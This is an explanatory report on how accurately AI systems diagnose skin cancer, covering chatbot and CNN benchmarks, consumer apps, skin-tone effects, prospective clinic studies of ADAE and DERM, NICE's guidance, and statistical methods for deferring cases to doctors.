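The general-purpose models behind chatbots can also interpret photographs. In October 2026, Lynch gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a close-up and a dermoscopic image of each of 200 biopsied lesions from MILK10k, and asked them to choose among six diagnoses. For comparison, Lynch fine-tuned Inception v3, the design that Esteva's team had used nine years earlier. The table shows how many lesions of each kind the models diagnosed correctly.

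| Pathology diagnosis | Lesions | Inception v3 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| Actinic keratosis | 20 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Nevus | 50 | 37 | 16 | 33 |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 50 | 26 | 13 | 6 |
| All | 200 | 125 | 84 | 85 |

The older network's overall lead of about 20 percentage points is too large to be sampling error, but 30 melanomas are too few to rank the three models on that disease. The network also had an advantage because its training images came from the ISIC archive, which distributes MILK10k, and so probably included other pictures from the same clinics and cameras. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which the test did not include.

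The number of correct diagnoses is a poor guide to how safe each model would be. GPT-6 Astra identified only eight of the 30 melanomas, but it called another 14 basal cell carcinoma, and a patient with that diagnosis would still see a specialist. Inception v3 called 14 of the 30 a nevus or a seborrheic keratosis, which are both benign. If a clinic had discharged patients on the first-choice diagnosis alone, it would have kept 16 melanoma patients using Inception v3 and at least 22 using GPT-6 Astra. A clinic would normally use a threshold for the total probability of cancer instead, and the ranking of the two models could then be different.

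Both chatbot models also made dangerous mistakes. Each misdiagnosed an early invasive melanoma on an ear as a seborrheic keratosis and advised that the patient could be discharged. GPT-6 Astra misdiagnosed another melanoma, which had very little pigment, as basal cell carcinoma and gave its confidence as 95%.

### Consumer apps and patients' own photographs

Researchers at Northwestern Medicine tested ten phone apps that some people use to check moles before seeing a doctor. They used images from nearly 200 patients and published the results on December 1, 2026. ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) reports that none of the apps met the accuracy benchmarks for both identifying suspicious lesions and ruling out harmless ones. One app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because an app able to detect one in seven of these melanomas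 would have less than a 5% chance of missing all 20.

The benchmarks also covered harmless lesions, because an app could catch all 20 melanomas by flagging every picture. Biopsy may not have been the reference standard for the harmless lesions, since ABC News describes a comparison with doctors' assessments.

Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, measured agreement with dermatologists, as they had no biopsy results. Their photographs came from SCIN, a collection of pictures that members of the public took of their own skin problems, mostly rashes and infections. Three dermatologists had each listed up to three possible diagnoses per case. The researchers combined two dermatologists' lists into a reference and scored the third dermatologist and the AI against it, repeating this with each dermatologist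 as the third.

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, ranked the reference's leading diagnosis first 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the dermatologists. On a looser measure, which counted a match if any suggestion appeared on either of the other two dermatologists' lists, the model scored 68.4% and the dermatologists 74.4%. The researchers chose low- to mid-priced models, so the strongest models available might have done better.

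Agreement was low partly because the answers had to match one of 370 categories exactly. Ringworm of the body and ringworm of the groin, for example, counted as different diagnoses. The 78 cases were also harder than average. The public files did not record which dermatologist had given which diagnosis, and the method for working this out tended to succeed on cases where the dermatologists were less certain.

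Because dermatologists' opinions were the reference, a model got credit for sharing their mistakes, which Lynch's test would have counted as errors.

The models' confidence ratings were also a poor guide to their uncertainty. Average confidence in the first choice was between 4.1 and 4.2 on a five-point scale, and it hardly varied between cases that dermatologists had found easy and hard. A clinic that referred only the cases with low AI confidence would therefore miss many that dermatologists find difficult. Adding the patient's age, symptoms and other details worsened Gemini 3 Flash Preview's results on all four measures of agreement, much as extra information had worsened PanDerm's, but improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on all four.

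### Why some images defeat both networks and dermatologists

Cino and colleagues showed six dermatologists the 190 images that every network had misclassified and 80 controls that every network had classified correctly. The dermatologists' diagnoses matched the label 29.6% of the time for the misclassified images and 66.2% of the time for the controls. The gap would probably have been smaller with randomly chosen controls, which would have included images that some networks misclassified.

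Poor image quality explains some of these failures. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because they were blurred or otherwise inadequate. Even if all 18 were among the difficult images, they would make up less than a tenth of that group. Milder blur may have affected others, but the figures do not support the researchers' description of image quality as "a primary driver" of the failures.

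Wrong labels are another possible cause, but probably not the main one. If they were, the dermatologists should often have agreed with one another on a different diagnosis, but their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.456 on the controls to 0.275 on the difficult images. The dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis on 14 difficult lesions labeled basal cell carcinoma, and it was never basal cell carcinoma. They usually chose actinic keratosis or squamous cell carcinoma. Because pathologists seldom misdiagnose basal cell carcinoma, most of these 14 labels are probably correct and the images misleading.

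The labels are less certain for melanomas and nevi (moles). The majority classified 18 of 58 difficult melanomas as nevi and 13 of 26 difficult nevi as melanomas. Pathologists often disagree about early melanomas and atypical nevi, so some of these labels may well be wrong even if they came from a biopsy.

Most of the difficult images are probably difficult because the lesion looks ambiguous or misleading in a photograph. Nearly all the difficult images with traceable labels showed lesions that a doctor had biopsied rather than diagnosed by eye, compared with about half of HAM10000 as a whole. Passing such an image to a dermatologist who sees only the photograph may therefore not help much.

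### Skin tone and the mix of diseases

Most public collections contain few images of dark skin. To test how much this matters, researchers assembled Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), the first public set to combine a wide range of skin tones with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021) reports that the area under the ROC curve for leading classifiers was 29% to 40% lower on DDI than in their original tests. Dark skin and uncommon diseases both contributed to the drop. Training methods designed to make networks more robust could not correct the problem without more diverse training images.

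Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two causes. They kept the weights of four pretrained networks fixed and trained a simple classifier on each network's output. One network had been fine-tuned on the 2019 ISIC images and HAM10000. Its balanced accuracy was 0.62 on familiar cancers and moles but only 0.21 on SCIN's seven broad categories, where guessing would score about 0.14. Two networks pretrained on a wider range of dermatology images scored 0.34 and 0.36 on SCIN, and one trained on everyday pictures scored 0.31.

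A classifier will do badly on diseases it wasn't trained to identify, so the researchers also checked whether the networks represented images of the same category in similar ways, which requires no diagnosis. For each image, they measured the share of its ten nearest neighbours in a network's internal representation that belonged to the same category. For the network trained on skin cancer, this share was 42 percentage points above chance on the kind of image it was trained on, but only six points above chance on SCIN. Training on a narrow range of diseases seems to have discarded visual information that matters for others.

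The task on DDI was to separate benign from malignant lesions. Balanced accuracy differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst of three skin-tone groups. The network trained on skin cancer images did worst on the lightest skin, while the one trained on everyday pictures did worst on the darkest.

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that the mix of diseases matters more than skin tone. Their evidence is stronger for a large effect of disease than for a small effect of skin tone. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, so a gap between the best and worst groups would usually appear by chance even if a network worked equally well on all of them. The SCIN and DDI scores come from different tasks. A classifier could still miss more cancers on dark skin, particularly on the palms and soles, where a larger share of melanomas occur in people with dark skin. The comparison of PanDerm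 with 652 doctors could not settle this either, since most of its patients were of European origin.

The way researchers group skin tones can also affect the result. Most use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and distinguishes light skin tones more finely than dark ones. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers and concluded that the fineness of these groups affects performance and bias. They recommend a scale that better represents the diversity of human skin. DDI combines the six types into three pairs, so the average for a pair could hide a problem confined to the darkest skin.

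### What biopsy-only test sets leave out

A classifier's specificity in a biopsy-only test is hard to apply to a clinic, because the benign lesions in the test had all worried a clinician. Suppose a classifier clears 60% of the benign lesions in such a test, a specificity of 60%. In a clinic, 900 benign lesions might include 100 equally worrying ones and 800 ordinary moles and keratoses. If the classifier clears 60 of the worrying lesions and 760 (95%) of the ordinary ones, it clears 820 of the 900, a specificity of 91%.

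The clinic may also see patients with rashes, scars and other conditions that doctors rarely biopsy as suspected cancers. If 200 of the 800 ordinary lesions were of this kind and the classifier flagged 47% of them, as the leading ISIC entries did with unfamiliar diseases, its specificity would drop to 82%. A biopsy-only test leaves out the easy moles that would raise the score and most of the unfamiliar conditions that would lower it, so its result could be too low or too high for a particular clinic.

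The proportions of each disease can also change which system is most accurate. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were nearly tied on Lynch's 200 lesions, 50 of which were nevi (moles). If most of the lesions had been nevi, Claude Fable 5.1 would have been far more accurate, because it recognised 33 of the 50 and GPT-6 Astra recognised only 16.

Verification bias affects sensitivity too, because the test includes only melanomas that a doctor suspected. The test also cannot measure how often a doctor seeing the patient in person would catch a melanoma that the classifier misses. In a clinic, a dermatologist can feel the lesion, compare it with the patient's other moles and arrange another visit, but a dermatologist tested on stored images has to rely on what is on the screen.

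## Prospective studies in clinics

In a prospective study, researchers choose their patients, measurements and scoring rules before anyone knows the diagnoses. They usually invite every eligible patient who comes to the clinic and photograph each lesion before a pathologist examines it. The study therefore includes unusual lesions and unclear photographs, which researchers working from an archive can leave out. If the entry rules are broad enough, each disease also appears in the study as often as it does in the clinic.

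ADAE, the open-source system that won the 2020 ISIC challenge, did worse on new patients than on stored images. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.95 on the challenge's test images. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.86 for patients in New York who had agreed to a biopsy. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.90 for patients at German hospitals, using one photograph per lesion. The drop partly reflects harder cases, because doctors had already found all the lesions in these two studies suspicious, whereas most lesions in the challenge collection had no biopsy.

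A prospective study can test an AI without letting it influence patients' care. In the German study and the two studies of DERM described below, doctors treated their patients without seeing the AI's output. These studies can measure the AI's accuracy, but not whether patients do better when a clinic uses it.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviews prospective studies, published between 2000 and July 2025, that tested AI or dermatologists on dermoscopic images of suspected melanomas. Each study had to include at least 20 melanomas confirmed by pathology. The researchers excluded studies that reported all skin cancers together, as well as AI results based on ordinary photographs or on analysis long after the visit. Of the 176 publications they screened, 11 qualified. Nine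 tested dermatologists alone, five tested AI alone, and one tested dermatologists using AI.

| | Pooled sensitivity (95% interval) | Pooled specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80.9% (63.6–94.5) | 75.6% (64.5–85.6) |
| Dermatologists alone | 78.6% (67.5–88.1) | 75.3% (63.3–84.3) |

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues conclude that AI performs at the level of dermatologists. The pooled averages only weakly support this, because the AI's sensitivity ranged from 16.4% to 100% across the combined results. The five AI studies supplied ten results, four of which came from DERM in routine use at two clinics. Most of the comparison is also indirect because the AI and the dermatologists usually assessed different patients. The researchers state that every pooled figure favoured AI, but the AI's pooled accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 75.3% for the dermatologists.

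Only three of the studies allowed a direct comparison between AI and doctors in the same clinic. In all three, the AI had higher specificity and somewhat lower sensitivity. In the study by MacLellan and colleagues, two algorithms had sensitivities of 88.1% and 83.1% and specificities of 78.8% and 75.3%, while the dermatologists had a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 29.3%. But the researchers counted a dermatologist's decision to remove a lesion as a diagnosis of melanoma. Doctors often remove lesions they think are probably harmless, so the dermatologists' low specificity mainly reflects caution.

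Another of the three, by Menzies and colleagues, also tested two algorithms. In its direct comparison, the meta-analysis reports specificities for both (94.0% and 98.3%) but only one sensitivity, 50.9%, compared with 61.8% for the dermatologists. The missing sensitivity is probably the 16.4% at the bottom of the overall range, which matches detecting nine of the study's 55 melanomas. If so, that algorithm missed about five in six melanomas, too many to be comparable to a dermatologist even with high specificity.

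Pathologists examined every lesion in five of the 11 studies, including only one of the five that tested AI alone. The count for AI alone may be two, because Marchetti's team enrolled only patients who had agreed to a biopsy. In the other studies, follow-up or expert opinion could establish that a lesion was benign. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, another meta-analysis, has the same weakness because it also accepts such studies.

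Nine of the 11 studies admitted only pigmented, mole-like or suspicious lesions, so they did not reflect the mix of lesions seen in a clinic. Nine of the 11 also did not report whether the pathologists knew the dermatologist's diagnosis. A pathologist who knows it may favour it when a slide is borderline, which would make the dermatologist look more accurate.

### A study with a tissue diagnosis for every lesion

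Between April 2021 and March 2023, dermatologists at eight German university hospitals photographed 1,910 suspected melanomas before removing them. At least one pathologist examined each lesion. Heinlein and colleagues used one hospital's lesions to set ADAE's threshold, aiming for a sensitivity of at least 85%, and tested it on 1,571 lesions from the other seven. ADAE received six dermoscopic images of each lesion and averaged its results across them. The dermatologists had examined the patients in person.

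| | Melanomas identified (of 653) | Other lesions cleared (of 918) |
|---|---|---|
| ADAE | 602 (92.2%) | 618 (67.3%) |
| Dermatologists | 479 (73.4%) | 760 (82.8%) |

The dermatologists favoured another diagnosis for melanomas in 174 patients but removed them anyway, so the table compares diagnoses rather than decisions about removal. It also omits any melanoma that the dermatologists did not suspect at all, because they would not have enrolled it.

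Heinlein and colleagues conclude that ADAE was more accurate overall, with a balanced accuracy of 79.8% against the dermatologists' 78.1% and a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵. That p-value is far too small, because the margin of error calculated from the published counts is about 2.5 points either way, which is larger than the 1.7-point lead. The researchers seem to have treated 1,000 computer-generated resamples of their data as independent observations. ADAE called lesions melanoma more readily than the dermatologists did, so its sensitivity was higher and its specificity lower, and both differences are much too large to be chance.

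The researchers also suggest that AI and dermatologists could do better together, since at least one of them was right about 623 of the melanomas (95.4%) and 833 of the other lesions (90.7%). No simple rule achieves both figures. If a clinic treated a lesion as melanoma whenever either one flagged it, it would catch the 623 melanomas but clear only 545 of the other lesions (59.4%). If it did so only when both flagged the lesion, it would clear the 833 other lesions but catch only 458 melanomas (70.1%). To improve on both measures, the clinic would need to know which of them to trust on each lesion.

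Confidence ratings might help in deciding when to rely on ADAE and when to rely on dermatologists. On the 240 lesions where ADAE was least confident, its balanced accuracy was 53%, close to guessing, while the dermatologists achieved 62%. On the 232 where it was most confident, it achieved 98% and they achieved 93%. Where the dermatologists were most confident, they achieved 90% and ADAE 82%. On the 36 lesions where they were least confident, they achieved 51% and ADAE 75%.

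ADAE also had weaknesses that don't show in its averages. At one hospital, it ruled out melanoma in only a third of the lesions that were not melanoma. Its sensitivity for melanomas without pigment was 37.5%, compared with 87.5% for the dermatologists, although there were only about eight such melanomas.

The pathology labels have errors too, since a panel from the same research group changed 15% of local diagnoses in a similar set of lesions. But no lesion in Heinlein's study was labelled benign on appearance alone.

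A 2023 study by Winkler and colleagues, one of the three direct comparisons in the meta-analysis, used differential verification, in which follow-up or expert consensus served as the reference for lesions that nobody suspected. The AI identified 31 of 38 known melanomas, a sensitivity of 81.6%, and cleared 88.9% of 190 other lesions. The dermatologists identified 84.2% of the melanomas and cleared 72.1% of the other lesions. If two of those 190 lesions were melanomas that both the AI and the dermatologists had missed, the AI's true sensitivity would be 31 out of 40, or 77.5%. Heinlein's design prevents this error, but only by excluding the ordinary lesions that nobody would remove.

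### DERM-003: dermatologists as part of the reference

Two prospective studies have compared dermatologists with DERM, the Skin Analytics system that can clear patients without a doctor's review. Company staff co-wrote both.

Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023) recruited 572 patients at four UK hospitals for the first study, DERM-003, reported in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*. Dermatologists selected lesions they considered suspicious, recorded a diagnosis for each and treated the patients as usual. Each lesion was photographed through a dermoscopic lens with three phones, and the researchers ran DERM on the images after the study ended.

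On iPhone 11 images, DERM had a sensitivity of 96.0% for cancer and a specificity of 45.0%, compared with 93.8% and 77.4% for the dermatologists' diagnoses. DERM would have flagged 55 of every 100 non-cancers, and the dermatologists 23. DERM's specificity was 41.6% with the iPhone 6S, the study's planned reference device, and 54.5% with a Samsung. Between any two phones, DERM's labels matched for only 60% to 73% of lesions.

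DERM-003 also missed its main targets. The researchers had planned to show that DERM's area under the ROC curve was above 0.9 for both squamous cell and basal cell carcinoma. They had assumed from laboratory tests that the true value was 0.98. On biopsied lesions photographed with the reference phone, both values were just under 0.9.

Of the 585 lesions analysed, 397 had a tissue diagnosis. For the other 188, the reference was the diagnosis of the dermatologist who had examined the patient, so the study measured the dermatologists' accuracy on those lesions against their own opinions. The *Committee discussion* from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on treatments and tests, describes a risk of bias because only one dermatologist supplied the reference for each unbiopsied lesion. Marsden and colleagues accept this and suggest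 that a panel would have been better.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of the effect. The dermatologists were automatically right about the 165 unbiopsied lesions they had called non-cancerous, so their roughly 73 false alarms must all be among the 159 biopsied lesions that were not cancer. Their specificity on those lesions was therefore about 54%, compared with about 28% for DERM with the reference phone. Biopsied lesions are harder to classify, so part of each drop in specificity is genuine. The dermatologists' lead shrinks from 36 percentage points to about 26 but remains large.

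The weak reference standard may also have made DERM seem less accurate than it was. By the same arithmetic, DERM flagged about 75 unbiopsied lesions as cancer, and all of them counted as false alarms because a dermatologist had thought them harmless.

The sensitivity figures depend less on unbiopsied lesions, because 237 of the 259 cancers had a tissue diagnosis. But about three-quarters of the cancers were basal cell carcinomas and only 16 were melanomas, so the 96.0% sensitivity mostly reflects detection of the least dangerous of the three main skin cancers. Marsden and colleagues also point out that the dermatologists sent the cancers they misdiagnosed for biopsy, so their decisions missed none of them. This result is partly circular, because a cancer that a dermatologist mistook for a harmless lesion and left alone would not have been counted.

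### DERM-005: patients referred by family doctors

The second study, DERM-005 (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*), tested DERM on patients more like those it is meant to sort. It recruited people whom family doctors had referred to a London hospital with a suspicious lesion. Dermatologists there normally assess such patients remotely from photographs (teledermatology). No dermatologist had filtered the lesions first, so cancer was much rarer than in the other studies. According to NICE, about 6% of urgent skin referrals prove to be cancer.

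| Study | How lesions entered | Cancers among lesions analysed | Lesions with a tissue diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinlein and colleagues | Dermatologist suspected melanoma and removed the lesion | 42% (melanoma only) | 100% |
| DERM-003 | Dermatologist found the lesion suspicious | 44% | 68% |
| DERM-005 | Family doctor referred the patient | 8% | 30% |

The study with the most realistic patients also had the fewest tissue diagnoses, because doctors had little reason to biopsy most of the lesions.

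The researchers wanted to know whether DERM could avoid biopsies or urgent appointments for more harmless lesions without missing more cancers. They set its thresholds to match the 91.5% sensitivity they expected of dermatologists, based on earlier research. The dermatologists in the study achieved a higher sensitivity. The table also includes a later analysis with the more sensitive thresholds that Skin Analytics was using in live services.

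| | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Remote dermatologists | 97.0% (88.7–99.5) | 71.9% |
| DERM, planned thresholds | 91.0% (80.9–96.3) | 83.2% |
| DERM, live thresholds | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | 73.3% |

With the planned thresholds, DERM cleared significantly more of the harmless lesions than the dermatologists did, but it found 61 of the 67 cancers while they found 65. It also classified one of the eight melanomas as benign. After the study, the researchers applied the live thresholds to the same lesions. DERM then found 63 cancers, including all eight melanomas, but its lead in specificity shrank from 11 points to about one. NICE's discussion gives only the sensitivity from this second analysis, 94.0%, and describes it as a result "in a real-world setting".

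With the live thresholds, DERM also flagged as cancer 35 lesions that the dermatologists had discharged, and nobody followed them up. If three of those were cancers, DERM's sensitivity would be 94.3% and the dermatologists' 92.9%, putting DERM ahead instead of the dermatologists. Any cancers that both missed would lower both figures. Marsden and colleagues could not have promptly recalled the patients to check, because they ran DERM long after the visits.

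The comparison excluded another seven cancers, three of them melanomas, because the lesions had no images, lay on scars or were too large for the lens. A clinic using DERM would need a separate route for patients like these.

### Why overlapping intervals do not show equivalence

NICE's committee acknowledged that neither study had tested whether DERM was as sensitive as dermatologists. But it noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and agreed that there was "no evidence to suggest that DERM is less sensitive". Overlap is more likely in a small study, even if one test is much worse, because the intervals are wider when there are fewer cancers.

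Two estimates can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. If two independent estimates have the same standard error, s, their intervals overlap until the estimates are 3.92s apart, but the difference becomes statistically significant at 2.77s.

To show that a new test is not meaningfully worse than an existing one, researchers first choose the largest loss they would accept, called the margin. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the tests (new minus existing). The new test is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin. The tests are equivalent, meaning neither is meaningfully better, if the whole interval also lies below the positive margin.

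In DERM-005, DERM missed four cancers at its live thresholds and the dermatologists missed two, a difference of three percentage points. The interval for this difference runs from about 10 points worse for DERM to 4 points better if they missed different cancers, and from about 7 points worse to 1 point better if DERM's four included the dermatologists' two. Both intervals include the possibility that DERM would miss five more cancers in every hundred than dermatologists would.

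A larger study could test whether DERM misses at least five percentage points more cancers than dermatologists do. If each missed 5% of cancers, including 1% that both missed, the study would need about 250 cancers to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap that large. At DERM-005's cancer rate, that means nearly 3,000 lesions. Ruling out a two-point gap with the same probability would require more than 18,000 lesions.

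DERM-003 would probably have passed a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin, because it included enough cancers and DERM's sensitivity was slightly higher than the dermatologists'. But its 16 melanomas are far too few to support a separate conclusion about melanoma. With the iPhone 11, DERM's sensitivity for melanoma was 93.3%, with a confidence interval from 66.0% to 99.7%.

A useful trial needs a requirement for specificity as well as non-inferior sensitivity. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* describes the main trial of DermaSensor, a handheld device that does not classify photographs and is unrelated to DERM. The trial covered 1,579 lesions at 22 primary care centres. The device's sensitivity was 95.5%, which met the test for non-inferiority to dermatologists' 90%, but its specificity was only 20.7%.

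NICE's position became more favourable to DERM between its draft and final guidance. In the consultation draft, NICE called it unclear whether DERM was as sensitive as teledermatology. The final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows the health service to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence, including a comparison of its accuracy with teledermatology's. But in March 2026, NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* moved that comparison from "essential evidence" to evidence that "further supports" a decision. The committee could therefore decide on routine use without a study large enough to show whether DERM misses more cancers than the dermatologists it would replace.

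## Methods for deciding when to hand a case to a doctor

A clinic would have needed to know whether to trust ADAE or the dermatologists on each lesion to gain from both in the German study. Deferral methods are designed to predict this. The simplest ones compare the network's output with a threshold. More complex ones also estimate how likely the doctor is to be right, using past cases that have both a doctor's opinion and a reference diagnosis.

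### Weighing a review against a missed cancer

Suppose that a doctor's review costs 1 unit, a missed cancer costs 1,000, and the doctor finds 95% of the cancers they review. Ignore the doctor's false alarms. If a lesion has a probability p of being cancer, clearing it without review has an expected cost of 1,000p. Reviewing it has an expected cost of 1 + 50p, because the doctor misses one cancer in 20. Clearing is cheaper only if

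1,000p < 1 + 50p,

which means that p must be below 1/950, or about 0.1%.

In general, the threshold for sending a case to a doctor is a cancer risk of r/(m × s), where r is the cost of a review, m the cost of a missed cancer and s the share of cancers the doctor finds. The threshold is higher for a less reliable doctor because their review is worth less. If a missed cancer costs 1,000 times as much as a review, and the doctor finds only a third of the cancers among lesions of a certain kind, clearing those lesions without review has a lower expected cost at any risk below about 1 in 333.

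The threshold can lead clinics with different cancer rates to different decisions about the same classifier. If 1% of lesions are cancers, a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity misses a cancer in about 1 in 1,390 of the lesions it clears, so discharging those patients would be cheaper than reviewing them all. If 6% are cancers, it misses one in about 220, and reviewing them all would be cheaper.

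Many deferral methods use the network's confidence in its most likely diagnosis instead of its total probability of cancer. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) traces this approach to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. If every error carries a loss of 1 and a doctor's review carries a loss of c, the network should decide only when its confidence is at least 1 − c.

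That rule treats all errors as equally bad. A network that gives a lesion a 90% probability of being a nevus and a 10% probability of being a melanoma is fairly confident, but in the example above, clearing the lesion has an expected loss of 100, compared with 6 for a review. *Risk-Aware Robust Learning* (Pereira and Cordeiro, 2026) raises a similar objection to research on noise-robust training, which mostly judges methods by accuracy even though a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm.

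### How accurate the probabilities must be

A threshold of 1 in 950 is useful only if lesions with that score really are cancers about that often. Networks tend to be overconfident, and the usual remedy is temperature scaling. For a choice between benign and malignant, the network produces a raw number z and converts it to a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

The temperature T starts at 1, and developers then choose the value that makes the probabilities best fit a separate set of labelled images. If z is −7, the probability of cancer with T = 1 is about 1 in 1,100, which is low enough to clear the lesion. With T = 1.5 it becomes about 1 in 107, and the lesion needs review. Scaling keeps the lesions in the same order of risk but can greatly change how many fall below the threshold.

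McKenna and Carse's *Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024) argues that calibration matters most near the thresholds a clinic might use, so they chose the temperature T using only images with a cancer probability below 0.5. On dermoscopic images from the 2019 ISIC challenge, one network's average calibration error in that range was 2.6 percentage points before scaling, 0.8 after ordinary temperature scaling and 0.6 with their method. Above 0.5, their method had about twice the error of ordinary scaling, but a clinic would refer those patients anyway.

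An average error of 0.6 percentage points is still more than five times the 0.1% threshold. The error may be much smaller among the lesions with the lowest scores, but an average over all scores below 0.5 cannot show that. To check directly, researchers would need about 2,850 lesions below the threshold, with no cancers among them, to be 95% confident that the true rate was under 1 in 950. If they found one cancer, they would need about 4,500 lesions. They would also have to examine every lesion well enough to find any cancers.

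Calibration also depends on how common cancer is. Suppose a developer calibrates a network on images of which 6% show cancer, and a specialist clinic then uses it on lesions of which 40% are cancers. Even if each disease looks the same in both places, a score of 0.1% at the clinic corresponds to a cancer risk of about 1%, ten times the threshold.

Calibration can also fail when a network is used on images that differ from those it was calibrated on. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained networks to distinguish melanomas from nevi and calibrated them on held-out images. The calibration data predicted that one network would be 90.7% accurate on photographs that a US Veterans Affairs hospital had taken for remote diagnosis, but its actual accuracy was 77.2%.

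The same network could also classify the same lesion differently in different pictures. Of 79 lesions that the hospital had photographed more than once, 24 scored above the decision threshold in some photographs and below it in others. Rotating or flipping a picture, or changing its brightness or contrast, moved the scores of 16 of 101 lesions across the threshold. With a threshold rule, whether a patient is discharged could therefore depend on which photograph the clinic used. Newer networks may be more consistent, but a clinic can easily check by taking several photographs of each lesion.

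### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system decides some cases and leaves the rest to a doctor. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and risk is its error rate on them. Researchers rank cases by the system's confidence and plot how risk changes as they include less confident ones. For example, if a network misclassifies 150 of 1,000 lesions but only 30 of the 600 it is most confident about, its risk is 15% at full coverage and 5% at 60% coverage.

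*Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) reports results for the small HAM10000 images in DermaMNIST. With a target error rate of 10%, two of the networks kept 56% and 63% of the images and were about 91% accurate on them. Doctors would have had to review the other 44% and 37%. These results are probably optimistic if the networks used DermaMNIST's standard split, which leaks information between the training and test images.

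The remaining 9% of errors could be false alarms or missed melanomas, and the risk-coverage curve counts them equally. A clinic can instead give each kind of error its own cost. If, in the earlier example, flagging a harmless lesion costs 20 units because it uses up an urgent appointment, flagging a lesion without a review has an expected cost of 20(1 − p). This is lower than the expected cost of a review, 1 + 50p, when p is above about 27%. The policy with the lowest expected cost is to clear lesions with p below 0.1%, send those above 27% to an urgent appointment without a review, and have a doctor review the rest.

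Other fields of medical imaging face a similar trade-off. In a test on eye images for glaucoma, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an error rate of 14.5% when a network decided only the 90% of cases in which it was most confident. Averaging the network's output over altered copies of each image reduced the error rate to 10.8%. Reducing it to 5% would have required handing about 39% of cases to a doctor.

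Developers can also train a network to abstain. Young and colleagues tried a method called the gambler's loss, which adds an abstain option to the network's possible answers. Networks trained this way were no better at choosing which cases to hand to a doctor than ordinary networks with a confidence threshold.

A model with a good risk-coverage curve can still give inaccurate probabilities. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) points out that researchers usually test either the curve or the probabilities, but not both. If a fault halved every cancer probability, the lesions would stay in the same order, and any curve based on that order would stay the same. But a clinic using the 1-in-950 threshold would clear lesions with up to twice the intended risk.

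### Images unlike the training data

Mohseni, Yap and colleagues (2021) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* that developers cannot train a network on every skin disease because some are extremely rare. Some systems therefore check separately for unfamiliar images. A common design compares the network's internal representation of a new image with its representations of the training images, and defers the case to a doctor if the new one is too far from all of them.

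Low confidence is a simpler but unreliable warning sign. Young and colleagues tested their network on actinic keratoses and seborrheic keratoses, neither of which was in its training data. Its confidence was lower for these lesions than for nevi, but about the same as for melanomas. A confidence threshold low enough for the network to classify most melanomas without a doctor would therefore also allow it to classify most of these unfamiliar lesions.

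Classifying a harmless keratosis as melanoma mainly wastes an appointment. Confidently classifying a rare cancer as a nevus is more dangerous, and neither a confidence threshold nor a cancer-probability threshold would catch that error. The winners of the 2019 ISIC challenge found that adding pictures of other conditions to the training data does not reliably help either.

### Conformal prediction sets

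Conformal prediction replaces the single diagnosis with a list long enough to include the correct diagnosis at a guaranteed rate. In the usual procedure, which Stutz describes, the developer runs the network on labelled images it was not trained on and records the probability it assigns to each correct label. With 999 images and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 100th lowest of those probabilities. For a new lesion, the list includes every diagnosis whose probability is at least the cutoff.

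Suppose the cutoff is 0.15 and a lesion is scored at 0.60 for nevus, 0.25 for melanoma, 0.10 for seborrheic keratosis and 0.05 for basal cell carcinoma. Its list would be "nevus, melanoma". A clinic could defer every lesion with a cancer on its list, or every lesion with more than one diagnosis on its list.

The guarantee holds even for a poor network, though its lists will be longer. But it requires new patients to resemble those in the calibration set, and it applies only to the average over all lesions. If 2% of lesions are melanomas, the lists could omit melanoma for every one of them and still meet a 90% target.

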